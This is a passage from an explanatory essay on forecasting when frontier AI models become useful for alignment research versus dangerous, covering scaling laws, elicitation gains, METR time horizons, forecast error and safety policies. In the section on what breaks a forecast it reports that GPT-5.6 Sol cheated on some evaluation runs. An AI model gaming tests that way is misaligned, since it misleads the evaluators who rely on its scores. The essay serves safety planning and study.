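OpenAI warned on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Astra reaching the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had come to that conclusion only the night before, from expert assessments and tests run over the previous few days, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI flags critical cybersecurity risk in AI model* (2026). A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws unaided, or by inventing and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended systems when given only a broad goal, according to The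 Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*.

OpenAI paused work already under way with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. The company had begun tightening security during Astra's development, with isolated test environments, restricted tools and stronger encryption of the weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The announcement came before customers had the model, early enough to protect the public from misuse by them, but too late to help decide how large a model to train or who inside the company should have access to it from the first day.

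### Building the forecast

The formula for the band can be run forwards in time:

1. Multiply the last model's base capability by the planned increase in training compute and by the expected gain from better algorithms and data.
2. Multiply the research gain (r) and the largest dangerous gain (a) by the improvement in elicitation expected before release.
3. Divide U and D by these future gains, which puts both edges of the band on the same scale as the planned model.
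4. Estimate how wrong each figure could be, and report the chance that the model ends up below, inside or above the band.

The safety margin for gains after testing then lowers the upper edge further.

In the earlier invented example, models become useful at 20 units and dangerous at 50. Suppose the developer's last model had 8 units of base capability. The next run will use three times the compute, and better algorithms should give another 1.5x, which makes 36 units. That is between today's two thresholds. But the release is six months away, and if elicitation improves at 3x a year for everyone, both thresholds will fall by a factor of 1.7, to about 12 and 29 units. The new model will then be above the dangerous threshold.

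Forecast error makes this harder. Suppose the developer's forecasts of base capability are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 and its forecasts of elicitation gains by a factor of 1.3. If the errors are independent, the combined forecast is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. If they also follow a bell curve on a log scale, the 36-unit plan has about a two in three chance of producing a model above the danger threshold. To cut that chance to 5%, the developer would have to aim for 13 units, which would leave a 40% chance that the model wasn't useful.

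If better forecasts reduced the typical combined error to 1.3x, the developer could aim for 19 units at the same 5% risk, and the model would be useful 97% of the time.

### Scaling laws fitted across existing models

The oldest method uses a scaling law, a formula that relates performance to training compute. A developer trains several sizes of the same kind of model, fits a curve to their results and extends the curve to the size it plans to build. Training these models is expensive, and a curve for one family of models doesn't transfer to a family with different data or algorithms.

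Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a cheaper way that uses models other people have already trained. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and looked for a few underlying abilities that explained them. A single general score accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three scores accounted for about 97%. Within a family, the general score rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

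general score = efficiency × log(compute) + constant

Model families differ in their efficiency and their constant, but the relationship between the underlying scores and performance on harder tasks is the same for all of them. Ruan and colleagues could therefore fit it on weak models and use it to predict strong ones. They used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, and only models smaller than Llama-2 7B to predict how much chain-of-thought reasoning would help larger models. If this works for other enhancements, a developer could estimate how its elicitation gains will grow with model size before training the large model.

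Safety teams most need forecasts for new model families, but the method can't provide them until somebody has trained and tested a few members of the family to measure its efficiency. Only the developer can do this early, by training small versions first. The general score also leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained, which could include an unusual skill at finding security flaws.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of forecasting the best models' scores. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure, either a combined benchmark score like Ruan's or a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The team fitted each method on older models and tested it on newer ones,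 using 38 models in all. These are the typical errors in percentage points:

| General measure used | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on release date did best, probably because release date reflects both growth in compute and better algorithms. But these forecasts don't account for a particular developer's plans, so they are the same whether the developer intends to use twice as much compute as its rivals or half as much.

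Even the good methods are imprecise compared with a narrow band. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, as in the earlier invented examples, an error of 9.5 points is equivalent to a 3x error in training compute, which is more than the width of a 2.5x band. Some of the tests also covered forecasts only two months ahead, so errors over a year are probably larger.

### Forecasts at two levels of elicitation

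Pimpale and colleagues forecast agents' scores twice, once for a simple scaffold and once for the best publicly known scaffolds, because the choice of scaffold can change a score substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with their simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

| | Simple scaffold | Best public scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
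| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking), January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| Cybench reaches 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

Better elicitation brings the 90% mark forward by nearly two years on software but only six months on hacking. The team thinks the hacking gain is smaller because people had put much less effort into eliciting Cybench performance. The six-month gain is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. If attackers put as much work into hacking scaffolds as programmers had put into coding scaffolds, the 90% mark on hacking could come well before December 2026.

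The forecast intervals are wide. For software with the best scaffolds, the 95% interval for reaching 90% runs from October 2025 to September 2027. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the team expected agents to match human experts around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The forecasts also leave out growth in inference compute, so the team says they could be too conservative.

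### METR's time horizon

A benchmark score stops being informative near 100%. METR's time horizon stays informative for longer because it has no fixed maximum. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty by the time a person needs, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in much less time.

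The horizon has grown exponentially, so a forecaster can extrapolate it from a starting point and a doubling time. The estimated doubling time depends on which models are included in the fit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about 197 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The forecast for six months later is

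horizon = 12 × 2^(182 / doubling time in days)

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after six months | Time to pass 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 197 days | 3.6x | 23 hours | 82 days |
| 131 days | 6.9x | 31 hours | 54 days |
| 89 days | 17x | 50 hours | 37 days |

The three forecasts differ by a factor of more than two after half a year. None could be checked on the same tasks, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. Even on the slowest trend, a forecast made in February would have passed 16 hours within three months.

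The starting point for a forecast is also uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, equal to nearly three months of progress at a 131-day doubling time. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have times from people who did them, and the rest have estimated times.

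### A check from November 2026

METR has since added more open-ended problems and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Press accounts of the results allow a rough test. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

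Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours, the three doubling times give horizons of about 25, 37 and 62 hours by then. A 40-hour week falls between the two faster forecasts and implies a doubling time of about 120 days. Opus 4.6's figure might also have been different on the new tasks, so this supports the two faster trends but doesn't show which is more accurate.

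In early 2026, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth in time horizons would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. The slowdown hadn't arrived by November, when time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing 10x a year.

The same update gives reason not to use one trend for both edges of the band. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is ordinary alignment work, so a developer that set its usefulness threshold at a 40-hour horizon on METR's checkable tasks might find that Astra had reached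 the threshold but still couldn't do that work.

A developer can still express both thresholds as horizons if it measures alignment research tasks and attack tasks separately. Suppose a model has a 12-hour horizon on both sets of tasks, and the developer puts the useful level at 20 hours and the dangerous level at 60. If both horizons double every 131 days, models become useful after about three months and dangerous after ten. If the research horizon doubles only every 197 days, models become useful nearly two months later but become dangerous on the same date.

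### What breaks a forecast

Forecasts based on training compute trends can be wrong because developers change how they use compute. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. A forecast from compute alone would have predicted a weaker model. Much of the improvement came from work after pretraining, which the compute figures in Pimpale and colleagues' scaling laws exclude.

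How testers score cheating can affect a forecast more than the choice of trend. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted runs where the model cheated. At a 131-day doubling time, that difference equals about 20 months of progress. A forecaster has to choose the rule for cheating before fitting the trend and apply it to every model, including older ones.

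Progress can also speed up, and outsiders may learn of it late. METR estimated that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a figure of 1.9x on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results. An earlier figure of 1.7x had left out some unreleased models. METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

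The earlier kind of forecast would fail if base capability grew twice as fast as expected. A developer that expects tenfold growth in a year expects 3.2x in six months. At twice the speed, it would get 10x in those six months, about 3.2 times the forecast, which is again an error larger than a 2.5x band.

Informed people have tended to underestimate AI progress. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, said in 2026 that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

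The opposite error is also possible. Naam argues that the gap he found between benchmark forecasts and everyday research is growing. Both he and Mowshowitz compare events with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over its own development. Mowshowitz thinks the speed-up at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam thinks agents' performance on everyday work is far behind it. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz is looking at a company's overall pace and Naam at single tasks.

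Forecasts of dangerous skills that a program can check have been too low more often than too high, while benchmark trends make open-ended research help look closer than it is. A developer that corrects for both errors will expect a narrower band between useful and dangerous capability than a single trend implies.

### What company policies ask for

The most demanding version is METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies to adapt. Under it, a developer whose models are still behind the frontier fits scaling laws to estimate how much training compute would take them past each warning threshold, and shares the estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months. Once its models are more capable, it also has to write a safety case before each increase in scale, arguing that the next model won't cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary protections.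 A third party has to approve the case, and training stops at the approved scale.

The template also calls for scaling laws that show how dangerous capabilities vary with elicitation effort as well as training compute. Most forecasts leave out elicitation effort. But the template leaves the thresholds blank, and a company can adopt it without filling them in, which is the difficult part.

Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up to work on safety, is looser. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) advises developers to consider planned increases in model size when scheduling tests, look for early signs that a capability is emerging, and identify which training runs need more thorough evaluation.

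Anthropic's May 2025 policy, since replaced, included informal forecasts. Anthropic called these open research questions and hoped to make them reliable enough for decisions about risk. It also planned to check a model's capability during pretraining. If it already had a model that needed stronger security than it could yet provide, it would pause any new training run that matched that model's capability. Such a check replaces part of the forecast with a measurement, but it measures only the raw model and misses any capability that elicitation adds later.

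A forecast is easier to trust when the forecaster has a track record. Before a training run, a developer could write down the base capability it predicts and the elicitation gains it expects by release, with a range for each. After testing the finished model, it could publish the results next to the prediction. After a few models, it would know whether its typical error is 1.3x or 3x, and therefore how far below the danger threshold it has to aim.
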